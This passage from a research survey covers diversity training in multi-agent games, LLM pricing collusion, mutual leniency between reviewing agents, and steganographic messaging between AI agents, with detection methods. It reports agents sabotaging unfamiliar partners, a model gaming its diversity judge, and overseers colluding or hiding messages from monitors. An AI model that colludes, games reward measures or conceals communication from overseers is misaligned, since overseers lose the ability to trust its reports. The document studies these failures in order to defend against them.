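The objective correctly gives no credit for a second always-left agent and full credit for an always-right one. But it also gives full credit to the agent in the last row, which plays left in nine of the ten rounds with its copy. This agent uses its opening move as a handshake, a way to find out whether its partner is a copy of itself. If the pair also lost five points for stopping, this agent would score 15 on the objective, and training would select it over the always-right agent.

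### Agents that spoil the game

Real training runs produced this kind of behaviour. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) studied agents playing Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints to help the team play its cards in order. The top score is 25, and three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. The baseline agents played three-quarters of their training games with copies of themselves and a quarter with a fixed partner. Training reversed the sign of the reward in the games with the fixed partner.

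These agents scored about 24 with their copies and almost nothing with the fixed partner. In each game with that partner, they played on average between 1.1 and 2.4 cards that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. They also sabotaged games with partners they had never trained with, playing about 1.6 such cards a game. They seem to have learned to recognise their copies and to sabotage games with everyone else.

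However, the baseline agents also played differently from the partner they had trained against. Their low cross-play scores therefore reflected both a real difference in conventions and deliberate bad play, and it was impossible to tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

Cui and colleagues removed most of the sabotage with a method called ADVERSITY. At every turn during training, the method randomly treats the partner as either a copy of the agent or the fixed partner, and reinterprets all the earlier moves to match, so the agent can't use those moves to tell which reward applies. Sabotage fell to 0.1 cards a game or less, about the normal rate of mistakes and risky bets.

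The resulting agents also treated unfamiliar partners more sensibly. One trained to differ from a partner called Rank Bot scored 2 with Rank Bot but about 20 with two other partners. The corresponding baseline agent scored about 1 or less with all three. But ADVERSITY depends on hidden information, because the same moves have to make sense under different assumptions about the cards, so it can't help in a game like Overcooked, where both players see everything.

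### Mixing self-play and cross-play

Sarkar and colleagues designed a remedy, called mixed play, for games without hidden information. Each mixed-play game begins with moves drawn at random from self-play and cross-play. At a random moment it switches to pure self-play without telling the agent, and only the moves after the switch count towards training. The full objective becomes

J(π, π) − α × J(π, π*) + β × (average score after the switch)

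where β is the weight on mixed play.

In the ten-round game, mixed play might open with a failed handshake and then continue with two copies of the same agent. An agent that responds by stopping gives up the nine points still available, whereas two always-right agents would collect them all. With enough weight on mixed play, the always-right agent therefore does better than the one that stops. But mixed play doesn't fully solve the problem even in this small game, because an agent could keep the handshake and choose right, instead of stopping, whenever the handshake failed. That agent would lose nothing in mixed play and would still mostly choose left with its copies.

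Sarkar and colleagues tested several values of β in Balance Beam, a game in which two players move along a line of five spaces and score when they land on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty.

| Weight on mixed play (β) | Score with a copy (best possible 2) | Cross-play games in which a player stepped off | Cross-play games identical to the existing convention |
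|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0% | 24% |

Agents trained without mixed play even gave up points with their own copies to establish the handshake, while agents trained with too much of it partly returned to the convention they were supposed to avoid. The best weight on mixed play was in between, and the researchers could identify it because they knew what good play looked like in this game.

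The remedy also produced more useful training partners. In Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues trained one agent on a set of conventions made with mixed play and another on a set made without it, then paired both with 25 people. The first agent scored 3.68 on average and the second 2.48. An agent trained only by self-play scored 2.08, while people paired with an expert human scored 3.25.

Sabotage can return when a population grows. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, trained eight agents to meet at any of four points in a space where crossing the boundary ended the game. With LIPO, which minimises cross-play scores without any safeguard, agents left the space in 59% of cross-play games. Mixed play reduced the average to 9%, but the rate varied widely between agents. The first six never left, the seventh left in 17.5%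 of games and the eighth in 57%.

A likely explanation is that the later agents had few new conventions left to find, since there were only four meeting points. When agents are rewarded for more difference than the task allows, the extra difference has to be artificial, just as accurate overseers with no honest disagreements left can only add false dissent.

Loo and colleagues reduced the average to 1.1% with simulated games. Their method can start a self-play game from any position that arises in cross-play, so agents get far more practice at cooperating after a bad start.

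Low cross-play scores can also mislead without any sabotage. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) describes a game with four useful strategies, one for each corner of a grid. Whenever cross-play has a positive weight, LIPO's diversity measure scores a population that uses two of the strategies twice each higher than one that covers all four.

### Requiring a reason for every strategy

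Handshakes work because an agent can tell its partners apart, and both ADVERSITY and mixed play try to prevent that. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, show that sabotage can pay even when agents can't tell their partners apart. In their example, two players each make a single move and share the resulting score:

| | Second player: C | Second player: D | Second player: E |
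|---|---|---|---|
| First player: A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| First player: B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose we want two different pairs of players. The sensible answer is one pair that plays A and C and another that plays B and E. Each pair scores 1 and both cross-pairings score 0, so the total objective is 2. If the first pair plays A and D instead, its own score falls to 0.9, but the cross-pairing of B with D scores −1. With a weight of λ on low cross-play scores, the total becomes 1.9 + λ, so the switch raises the total whenever λ is above 0.1. With the weight of 0.25 that Lauffer and colleagues used in their experiments, the total is 2.15.

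Making the players unsure of their partner's identity would not help here, because they have nothing to observe. The sabotage can be recognized because D is a worse move than C whatever the other player does. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require each agent to be rational, meaning its strategy must be the best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out D but allows C and E.

Their method, Rational Policy Gradient, enforces the condition by changing whom each agent trains with. Every agent gets a training partner called a manipulator and learns mainly to score as well as it can with that partner. The manipulator has the diversity objective, which it can pursue only by playing in a way that makes a different strategy worth learning for the agent. To do this, it calculates how its own play will affect the agent's next training steps. The researchers discard the manipulators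 after training.

They compared the method with two earlier ones in the Cramped Room, a small Overcooked kitchen:

| Method | Score in self-play | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Low cross-play objective alone | 240 | 1.25 |
| With mixed play | 220 | 2 |
| With Rational Policy Gradient | 240 | 240 |

The first two methods produced agents that scored as very diverse by the usual measure. But when those agents met a partner from another pair, they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve a meal. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen has hardly any truly incompatible strategies. This is the clearest case of agents that scored as diverse while using much the same strategy, and mixed play didn't prevent it.

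The finding also casts doubt on other reported successes. In the same kitchen, agents trained with Loo and colleagues' method served 10.2 dishes when paired with copies of themselves and 0.4 when paired with each other. Loo and colleagues count such gaps as evidence of diversity, but they directly measured sabotage only in the meeting-point game, so their kitchen agents may have been blocking one another too.

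Rational Policy Gradient found different strategies in a game where agents collect red or green coins and score when they bring the same colour. It produced one agent that preferred red and one that preferred green. When the two met, they began with different colours, then responded to the mismatch by collecting a matching coin for part of the reward. Agents trained with mixed play scored nothing together. When the researchers added a square that took points from both players, those agents learned to use it in cross-play.

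Taken literally, the rationality condition would allow the handshake agent from the ten-round game, which is a best response to its own copy because with a copy it never reaches the point where it would stop. In practice, training also includes some games with the other agents, in which each agent earns a small reward for doing well. Lauffer and colleagues added these games to keep the agents familiar with the partners they would meet in tests, but sabotage in these games also lowers an agent's reward. The games may have contributed to the perfect cross-play score in the Cramped Room. The method takes about three times as long to train as the basic diversity objective, and it isn't guaranteed to always find rational strategies.

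### A diversity reward for language models

Diversity rewards can also misdirect the training of language models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, studied whether a model solves mathematics problems in different ways, such as with algebra or geometry. Training a model to give correct answers tends to narrow its range of approaches. Some methods try to preserve variety by rewarding different wording or equations. In one case, 81% of the gain in varied wording came from solutions that used the same approach.

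Lee and colleagues then tried rewarding different approaches directly. They trained a small Qwen model and used a larger Qwen model as the judge, to group the correct solutions to each problem by approach. Solutions in smaller groups earned more. In one version, the bonus for a solution in a group of n was 1/√n. A separate judge, GPT-5.2, was not used in the training. Its judgments had matched human labels on 85% of solution pairs, and on 62 of the 64 pairs where the human annotators agreed with each other.

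The table shows the average number of approaches that each judge found among 16 correct solutions to a problem:

| Training | Judge used in training | Held-out judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Correct answers only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| With a bonus of 1/√n | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| With a smoothed version of that bonus | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| With a bonus of 1/n | 1.71 | 1.49 |

Two of the three bonuses slightly increased variety compared with training for correct answers only, according to the judge used in training, but all three reduced it according to the held-out judge. Both judges found less variety than before training. With the 1/√n bonus, the number of approaches fell by 18% according to the training judge and 38% according to the held-out judge.

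The model had apparently learned to write solutions that the training judge would put in separate groups, even though they used the same approach. This required only a flawed measure that training could exploit, not coordination with another model. The evidence comes from one small model, and a stronger judge might be harder to fool. But the bonuses slightly raised the model's accuracy, so a developer who relied on accuracy and the training judge could have concluded that at least two of them worked.

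Language models that haven't trained against one another don't seem to have this problem with unfamiliar partners. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) teamed Grok 3 Mini with o4-mini in Hanabi. Teams of Grok 3 Mini copies averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini copies averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. Older game-playing agents typically do much worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. This preliminary evidence from one pair of models suggests that sabotage comes from the training objective, not from mixing models.

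### A population without a diversity bonus

Population training can also maintain variety without measuring it. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to write and solve their own programming problems. The baseline, a single model that did both, soon settled on easy problems it could reliably solve. By step 100 it was producing programs as trivial as one that multiplies a number by three.

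PopuLoRA uses four teachers to write problems and four students to solve them. All eight use the same underlying Qwen model, each with its own small set of added weights. A program runs the code to check every answer. Students earn rewards for correct solutions, and a teacher earns 1 minus the share of its student's attempts that succeed. A teacher earns nothing if every attempt fails, so impossible problems aren't rewarded, and it loses a point for an invalid problem. Every ten steps, PopuLoRA replaces the weakest quarter of the teachers and of the students with altered or combined versions of the best ones.

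In this population, problems grew more complex during training and continued to cover new ground. Students sometimes fell behind their teachers and then caught up. The average member of the population also did better than the baseline on tests it hadn't trained for:

| Test | Single model | Population average |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 69.3% | 70.8% |
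| LiveCodeBench (recent contest problems) | 17.3% | 27.0% |
| Average of seven mathematics tests | 34.1% | 38.2% |

Each member received as much training as the single model, so the population used more computing power, though training took only 1.31 times as long. Most of the benefit may not depend on a population. One teacher and one student were enough to avoid the collapse and beat the single model on most tests, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues consider the separation of roles the main cause of the improvement.

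PopuLoRA has no diversity score to exploit. It rewards a teacher when its student fails and the student when it succeeds, which resembles the opposed goals that Drexler recommends for proposers and critics. But this arrangement relies on a program that can check every answer, which a company doesn't have when it wants to know whether copying a database was legitimate.

### Overseers trained to disagree

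The most directly applicable lesson is that a measure of disagreement can become a target. Suppose the company has an overseer that is wrong on 10% of cases, and trains a new one that happens to share all its blind spots. The company rewards the new overseer for accuracy on cases it reviews alone and for disagreement with the old one on cases they both review.

If the new overseer can tell which cases are shared, perhaps because the old overseer's report is attached, it can give its honest verdict when it works alone and contradict the old overseer on a random 18% of the shared cases. The company will then measure 90% accuracy and 18% disagreement, the same as for two independent overseers. But both overseers will be wrong on 8.2% of shared cases, compared with 1% for an independent pair. The new overseer will be wrong on 24.4% of the shared cases, because most of the verdicts it contradicts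 are correct.

Measuring accuracy and disagreement on the same cases would expose this, if the company knows the right answers. Hiding which cases count towards which reward would also help, for the same reason mixed play does. Lee and colleagues' result suggests keeping at least one measure of diversity out of training. The company could also make the bonus for disagreement smaller than what an overseer loses by being wrong.

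The experiments are weaker evidence about whether overseers would behave like this. None of these agents was an overseer, and their training directly rewarded low scores with certain partners, which sabotage was an efficient way to produce. An overseer whose reward depends only on accuracy has no such incentive. Sabotage was also easy to recognise in these games. A player who steps off a line or blocks the plates is obviously playing badly, but an overseer's mistaken objection to a database transfer can look like a careful one.

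The agents used handshakes to decide whether to cooperate on the task their designers had set, which is not collusion either. Nobody tested whether they would cover up each other's mistakes. Still, an overseer that can recognise its copies has one of the abilities it would need to judge them leniently. An overseer that submits a single verdict without seeing anyone else's work cannot exchange handshakes. If overseers do exchange messages, the company can adapt Cui and colleagues' test with unfamiliar partners. It would replace one panel member with a model the others have never encountered, give the panel the same evidence, and check whether the remaining members' verdicts change.

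## Pricing agents: does mixing models break up collusion?

The agents in those games cooperated on tasks that their designers had set. AI agents that set prices for competing sellers can cooperate at customers' expense, because all the sellers profit when prices stay high. Researchers can swap one model for another in such a market and measure how the price changes, so these experiments come closer than most to testing Drexler's claim that diversity blocks cooperation between AI systems.

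### What keeps a high price stable

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four sellers. In each period they set their prices simultaneously, without communicating, and the cheaper sellers attract more customers. Each unit costs a seller 1.00. If every seller maximises only its own profit for the current period, they all charge about 1.33 and earn 0.08 each, which is the competitive outcome. If they set prices together, as a monopoly would, they charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each.

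Each seller has an incentive to undercut the high price. A seller that charges 1.50 while the others charge 2.05 earns 0.34 in that period. The prospect that the others will cut their prices in return can deter it. When this prospect keeps prices high without any message or agreement, the sellers are colluding tacitly.

Suppose the others respond to any undercutting by charging the competitive price from then on. Undercutting then earns 0.34 once and 0.08 in every later period, while colluding earns 0.20 in every period. As in Christiano's cookie game, the comparison depends on δ, the value today of a unit of profit in the next period, which economists call the discount factor. Colluding is at least as good if

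0.20 / (1−δ) ≥ 0.34 + 0.08 × δ / (1−δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives 0.20 ≥ 0.34 − 0.26δ, so δ must be at least 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54. A smaller cut, to 1.60, would earn about 0.355 and raise the threshold slightly, to 0.56. In general, if U is the profit from undercutting, C the profit from colluding and N the competitive profit, the condition is

δ ≥ (U − C) / (U − N)

Every seller has to meet it, because a single impatient one will undercut the rest.

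The threat also works only if the others notice the cut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, analysed a similar market with two sellers, in which the rival detects undercutting with probability ρ. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (U − C) / (U − C + ρ(C − N))

With the profits in Lee's market, a 50% chance of detection raises the threshold from 0.54 to 0.70, and a 10% chance raises it to 0.92. If the rival never notices, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

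Language models can settle on high prices even when nothing in their instructions suggests it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two of them set prices for competing sellers. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation or retaliation, yet prices quickly settled above the competitive level. They then rewound some markets and replaced the agents' reasoning with passages from other sessions that advised avoiding a price war. Prices ended up substantially higher, so reasoning about retaliation seems to have contributed to the high prices.

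### Changing one difference at a time

Keppo and colleagues tested which differences between sellers weaken collusion. Most sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The instructions set each agent's patience by giving it a discount factor of 0.95 or 0. Some agents competed against a Q-learning agent, an older kind of program that keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and updates it by trial and error. Each arrangement had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods, and prices counted as settled once they had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods.

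| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price of 1.47 | Periods until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Patient agent and Q-learning agent, no longer learning | 1.51 | 2% | Never |
| Patient agent and Q-learning agent, still learning | 1.58 | 8% | Never |
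| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |

These results don't show that difference itself weakens collusion. The pair with unequal patience ended up about halfway between the two matched pairs, so the lower price may come from having one impatient seller. Keppo and colleagues didn't test two sellers that both lacked data on their rival's prices, so the fall to 7% could come from less information rather than unequal information.

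The Q-learning agents are a clearer case of mismatch. They had learned to set prices by playing against other Q-learning agents. The language model tried to hold a steady price, but the Q-learning agent kept jumping between prices, and the language model eventually cut its own price.

A difference in size between the two sellers' models had almost no effect on the final price. In a typical run, the larger model kept its price near 1.82 for the first 344 periods, while the smaller one experimented more widely and gradually learned to stay close to that price. The larger model then moved slightly lower, to about 1.75, and both remained well above the competitive level. The size difference therefore gave the sellers complementary roles, with one providing a reference price and the other adjusting to it. Both models came from the same family and had the same patience and information, so this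 didn't test mixing providers.

Five further runs of each arrangement with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, gave weaker effects. Two patient agents priced 57% above the competitive level, compared with 36% for pairs with unequal patience and 42% for pairs with unequal access to data. The patient pairs' average price was 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. At 2.31, so many customers leave that the sellers earn less than they would at a lower price. By the market's demand formula, two sellers charging 2.00, the average for pairs with unequal patience, would earn about 40% more than two charging 2.31. Mixing therefore lowered the price here but probably raised the sellers' profits.

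Adding sellers also weakened collusion, though less than reported. With three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents, Keppo and colleagues report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level. They used the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, as the baseline throughout, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. In Lee's market, which has the same costs and demand, it is 1.33 for four sellers. The four agents' average price of 1.63 is 23% above that, about the same percentage as with two agents. Five agents were still about 15% above the competitive price for five sellers, roughly 1.31, although their prices never settled.

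### Four providers' models in one market

Lee varied the provider, using the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models with little or no reasoning. There were eleven market compositions: four with a single model, six with two sellers each from two models, and one with all four models. Each had 20 runs of 200 periods. The collusion index for a market is

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

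so 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. Among the uniform markets, Claude's averaged 0.79, Gemini's 0.72, DeepSeek's 0.24 and GPT's −0.15. The low figure for GPT doesn't indicate competition. Its sellers charged 2.62 on average, more than a monopoly would, and drove customers away.

| Mixed market | Collusion index | Average of the matching uniform markets | Runs in which prices settled |
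|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 of 20 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 of 20 |

Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and uniform ones 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market. None of the differences for the two-model markets was significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the table is better read as an overall pattern than as separate findings.

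The result for the fully mixed market doesn't show that more variety is better either. Two of the two-model markets had a lower average index than the fully mixed market, and both included GPT, whose prices kept drifting. Prices settled in only 6 of the 60 two-model runs with GPT, compared with 50 of the 60 without it. The fully mixed market also includes GPT, so this drift may account for some of the effect.

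Opening prices explain much of the pattern. Gemini sellers always started at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50. In most markets without GPT, prices fell for up to 30 periods and then stayed nearly fixed. Markets with Gemini tended to settle at a higher price, which sometimes hurt the sellers. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices never moved from 3.00 and each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit, though the agents described this outcome as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

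The seller that kept the price high usually gained less than its partner. In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small gap gave DeepSeek's sellers an index of 0.87 and Gemini's 0.59. Economists call this pattern price leadership, in which the leader keeps the price up and the followers charge slightly less and take more of the customers. It can last only if the leader tolerates being undercut. After the first 30 periods, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time.

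Pricing by pairs of identical models also varies widely in other experiments. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), a study of nine model families, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sellers priced above the competitive level in about 99% of rounds, while Llama 3.1 8B sellers mostly sold below cost under one set of instructions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of rounds above the competitive level fell from 99% to 53% when the instructions changed. A model's tendency to collude under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to what it will do under another.

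### Written bans and fines

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a market where two firms choose how much of two goods to produce. Some pairs used the same model, and others used models from different providers. The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each mostly leaves one good to the other firm. A score from 0 to 4 measures how far they do this.

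| Pairs | No rules | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
| Different providers | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

Using models from different providers didn't help, and a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions didn't reliably help either. Severe collusion was much less common when a program watched the quantities each firm produced and issued warnings, then fines of up to 100% of a round's profit, and in the worst cases a temporary suspension. It occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the ban and 6% with penalties.

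The reasoning behind the penalties is that colluding stops paying when

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding

where p is the chance of a penalty and S is its cost. This works even if the agents have no objection to colluding. But the program based its penalties on the same measures of concentration and specialisation that determine the collusion score. Some of the improvement may therefore mean only that the firms learned to avoid those patterns. Total profits fell by 16%, but probably in part because of the fines themselves.

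Instructions had a much stronger effect in Keppo and colleagues' market. When they told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. The ban in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market instead raised the average score of GPT-5 Mini pairs from 2.93 to 3.60. The wording differed, and an instruction to avoid high prices may be easier for a model to interpret than one to avoid dividing the market. A company shouldn't assume an instruction against collusion will work for overseers just because it worked for the same model in another task.

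### Which differences matter

The studies seem to disagree about diversity mainly because they varied different things. Patience and information affect the conditions for collusion directly, through δ and ρ. A Q-learning agent cannot interpret a steady price as an invitation to cooperate. Changing the provider does not by itself alter patience, information or the ability to interpret prices this way. The sellers still want high profits, see every price and can respond to each other. Changing the provider does affect their starting prices and how readily they follow each other's prices, which can raise prices as well as lower them.

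*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that the information agents receive matters. In its main market, all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Agents that saw both sellers' full price history and chose a new price every period could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Other agents received only summaries and chose a set of prices, with a probability for each, to use over the next 25 periods. Against copies, these agents moved towards the competitive price.

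Pairing an agent that could see the full history with one that couldn't didn't guarantee low prices. In some markets, the agent with the history set a high price, and the other learned from its own profits how far below that price to stay. The first agent sometimes cut its price briefly to win back customers, then raised it again. Both sellers could keep their prices above cost, so withholding the history from one seller was less effective than withholding it from both.

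Evidence from real markets doesn't settle whether mixing models breaks up collusion. An earlier study of German petrol stations, which Lee and Keppo et al. both cite, found that margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Keppo et al. take this as a sign that collusion may require similar algorithms, but the two firms could have used software from different suppliers.

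### High prices without a threat

High prices don't prove that sellers are deterring one another from undercutting. To test for deterrence, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, made two copies of a running market with the same random seeds, forced a seller in one copy to cut its price by 10% for a single period, and compared how its rival behaved in the two copies. If fear of retaliation keeps prices high, the rival should respond more strongly than a seller that cares only about current profit, and the seller that cut its price should lose money overall.

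They used the test on small Qwen models, some trained against a rival that copied their last price and others against a rival that repeatedly undercut them. When paired with copies of themselves, the best-performing agents of both kinds charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so prices and profits could not distinguish them. But they responded differently to the forced price cut. The agents trained against the copying rival ignored it, so undercutting them was profitable. In four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival, the agents matched the cut and made it unprofitable.

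Among nine pricing agents that were given instructions but no further training, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Many high prices had simpler causes, such as fixed rules of thumb. Retaliation was rare in Lee's settled markets, which suggests that habit may have played a part there too. The discount-factor condition describes sellers that weigh the threat of punishment, so making agents less patient may not change prices that they keep high by habit.

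A principal could adapt this test for overseers by copying a panel's state, forcing one overseer in one copy to raise an alarm that the panel would normally not raise, and comparing the other overseers' later verdicts between the two copies. If they started to penalise that overseer, for example by rejecting its reports, this would point to collusion sustained by retaliation. If nothing changed, their earlier silence might come from habit or a shared blind spot.

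### What overseers would gain from leniency

Sellers profit directly from high prices, but an overseer gains nothing from approving a theft unless its rewards favor leniency. The company could create that incentive by retraining any overseer that raises an alarm alone. Having two overseers check each other's work is also risky. Suppose each piece of work has a flaw, and each overseer earns 1 point when the other approves its work and r points for reporting the other's flaw.

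If both are lenient, each earns 1 per round. An overseer that reports while the other is still lenient earns 1 + r once. If both report from then on, each earns r. Putting these amounts into the discount-factor condition gives

δ ≥ ((1 + r) − 1) / ((1 + r) − r) = r

If the reward for reporting, r, is small, even an impatient overseer would do better under mutual leniency, but that advantage disappears when r is 1 or more. An overseer also loses a point when the other reports it, so it knows immediately and can easily retaliate.

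A panel that reviews a separate agent can avoid much of this if the company applies Drexler's conditions, with private verdicts and a restart after each action. If an alarm stops the agent, the overseers may still learn that somebody reported it, so the company would also have to hide the outcome from them.

The company has another advantage that customers lack, because a single honest overseer can stop a violation if one alarm is enough. A seller that undercuts its rivals takes some of their business but doesn't stop them from charging high prices. Mixing providers would help if it made an honest overseer more likely. It might do harm if the overseers can see each other's verdicts and the others copy the most lenient model.

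In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied agents that do check each other's work. Two agents each looked for bugs in a piece of code, then decided whether to approve the other's result. The rules let an agent approve only after reading the other's complete log. But the logs ran to thousands of characters and messages were limited to 200, so rejecting was the only verdict that followed the rules. Agents earned 10 points for judging the other's work correctly, which usually favoured approving it anyway.

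Cahyono selected pairs that had already approved each other's work twice, 15 for each of three models. After the reward stopped and the agents knew it, mutual approval continued in 56% of later rounds for GPT-6-Luna, 100% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One Gemini agent wrote, "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and then approved. Pairs that had never received a reward did not approve each other's work at all. Leniency that continues after the reward stops can therefore come from earlier collusion rather than an innocent blind spot, unless the principal has also wiped the overseers' memory.

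Replacing one agent with a newcomer from another provider didn't prevent mutual approval while the reward continued. Mutual approval returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents started fresh. Without the reward, newcomers of the same model never approved, although their experienced partners often still did. Wiping both agents' memories ended mutual approval once the reward had stopped, but with the reward still in place, DeepSeek pairs returned to it in all 15 runs.

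This was a weaker form of collusion than a price cartel, because nothing in the reward required the two agents to agree. Cahyono then removed the message limit, which let the agents read the complete logs, and planted faulty work. Agents that had learned to ignore a rule they couldn't follow, and had routinely approved each other, now rejected the faulty work in 133 of 135 cases.

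## Hidden messages between AI agents

Sellers can keep prices high without communicating, but colluding overseers may need to tell each other more, such as which violation to let through. If the company reads everything they write, they would have to hide the message inside ordinary text. This is called steganography, and it conceals from an observer that the parties are communicating, whereas encryption conceals only what a message says. An agent could also send hidden messages to its overseer, and the company can't close that channel because the overseer has to read the agent's work.

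Experiments since 2024 have shown that language models can communicate covertly. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) write in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that the main obstacle is settling on a shared scheme without prior agreement.

### Two definitions

The cryptographer Christian Cachin's definition, from 1998, compares ordinary text with text that carries hidden messages. Write P(x) for how often a text x occurs among ordinary texts and Q(x) for how often it occurs among message-bearing ones. The relative entropy measures how far apart the two distributions are:

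D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

If D is zero, nobody can detect the messages by reading the text. For other values, Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, derives a limit that applies to every possible detector:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(D/2)

Suppose overseers use the word "routine" in 50% of ordinary reports and 55% of reports with hidden messages, and the reports don't differ in any other way. D is then 0.005, so a monitor that tolerates false alarms on 1% of ordinary reports can catch at most 6% of the hidden messages. Over 100 independent reports, D adds up to 0.5 and the limit rises to 51%. Examining longer records therefore helps a monitor, unless D is zero.

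This definition requires a sample of ordinary text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that collecting one from a language model is circular, because somebody would first have to know which texts contain no hidden messages. Their own definition asks how much more useful a text is to its intended reader than to a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code:

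gap = (reader's score with the text − reader's score without it) − (sentinel's score with the text − sentinel's score without it)

For example, an auditor might ask which of two servers the agent will copy data to next. Without the agent's report, an overseer and the sentinel are each right 50% of the time. With the report, the overseer is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. The report raises the overseer's accuracy by 40 points and the sentinel's by 10, so the gap is 30 points. If the report named the server openly, both would reach 90% and the gap would be zero.

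The gap depends on which model is used as the sentinel. In one test, a weak sentinel gained more from plainly written reasoning than the stronger reader did, which made the gap negative. In another, the reader was a specially trained version of GPT-4.1, and the gap was smaller with sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than with sentinels based on GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that related models may be able to decode part of each other's text, though stricter safeguards in the newer models could also explain the difference.

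The same text can show no gap on one question and a large gap on another, so the auditor needs some idea of what the colluders might be discussing. A gap also shows only that the reader could use the hidden information, not that it did.

### Checking whether the partner reacts to wording

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests for that use directly. The auditor reads every message, keeps the prompts the agents received and can rerun them with changes, but doesn't need to decode anything or see inside the models.

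The auditor first rewords a suspicious message without changing its meaning. It then runs the suspected partner several times on each version and compares how often the partner takes each action. If p and q are the shares of runs that end in a given action under the two versions, the partner's reaction is

½ × Σ |p − q|

where the sum covers all the actions. Next, the auditor repeats the test with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that has the partner's role and the public history but not its private instructions or notes. The final score is the partner's reaction minus the outsider's.

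Suppose rewording an agent's report lowers an overseer's approval rate for an action from 90% of runs to 30%, and an outsider's from 50% to 45%. The score is the overseer's drop minus the outsider's, or 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The comparison with the outsider is necessary because an honest overseer may also be somewhat sensitive to wording.

Denamganaï tried this in a simulated auction where all the agents ran DeepSeek V4 Flash. Private instructions to some pairs of sellers included a code based on the wording of messages. For comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 read all the sellers' messages and judged whether each market contained collusion.

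| Type of market | Listening score | Markets flagged by the message reader |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated intentions | −0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and hidden code | 0.59 | 6 of 10 |
| Hidden code and openly stated intentions | 0.48 to 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

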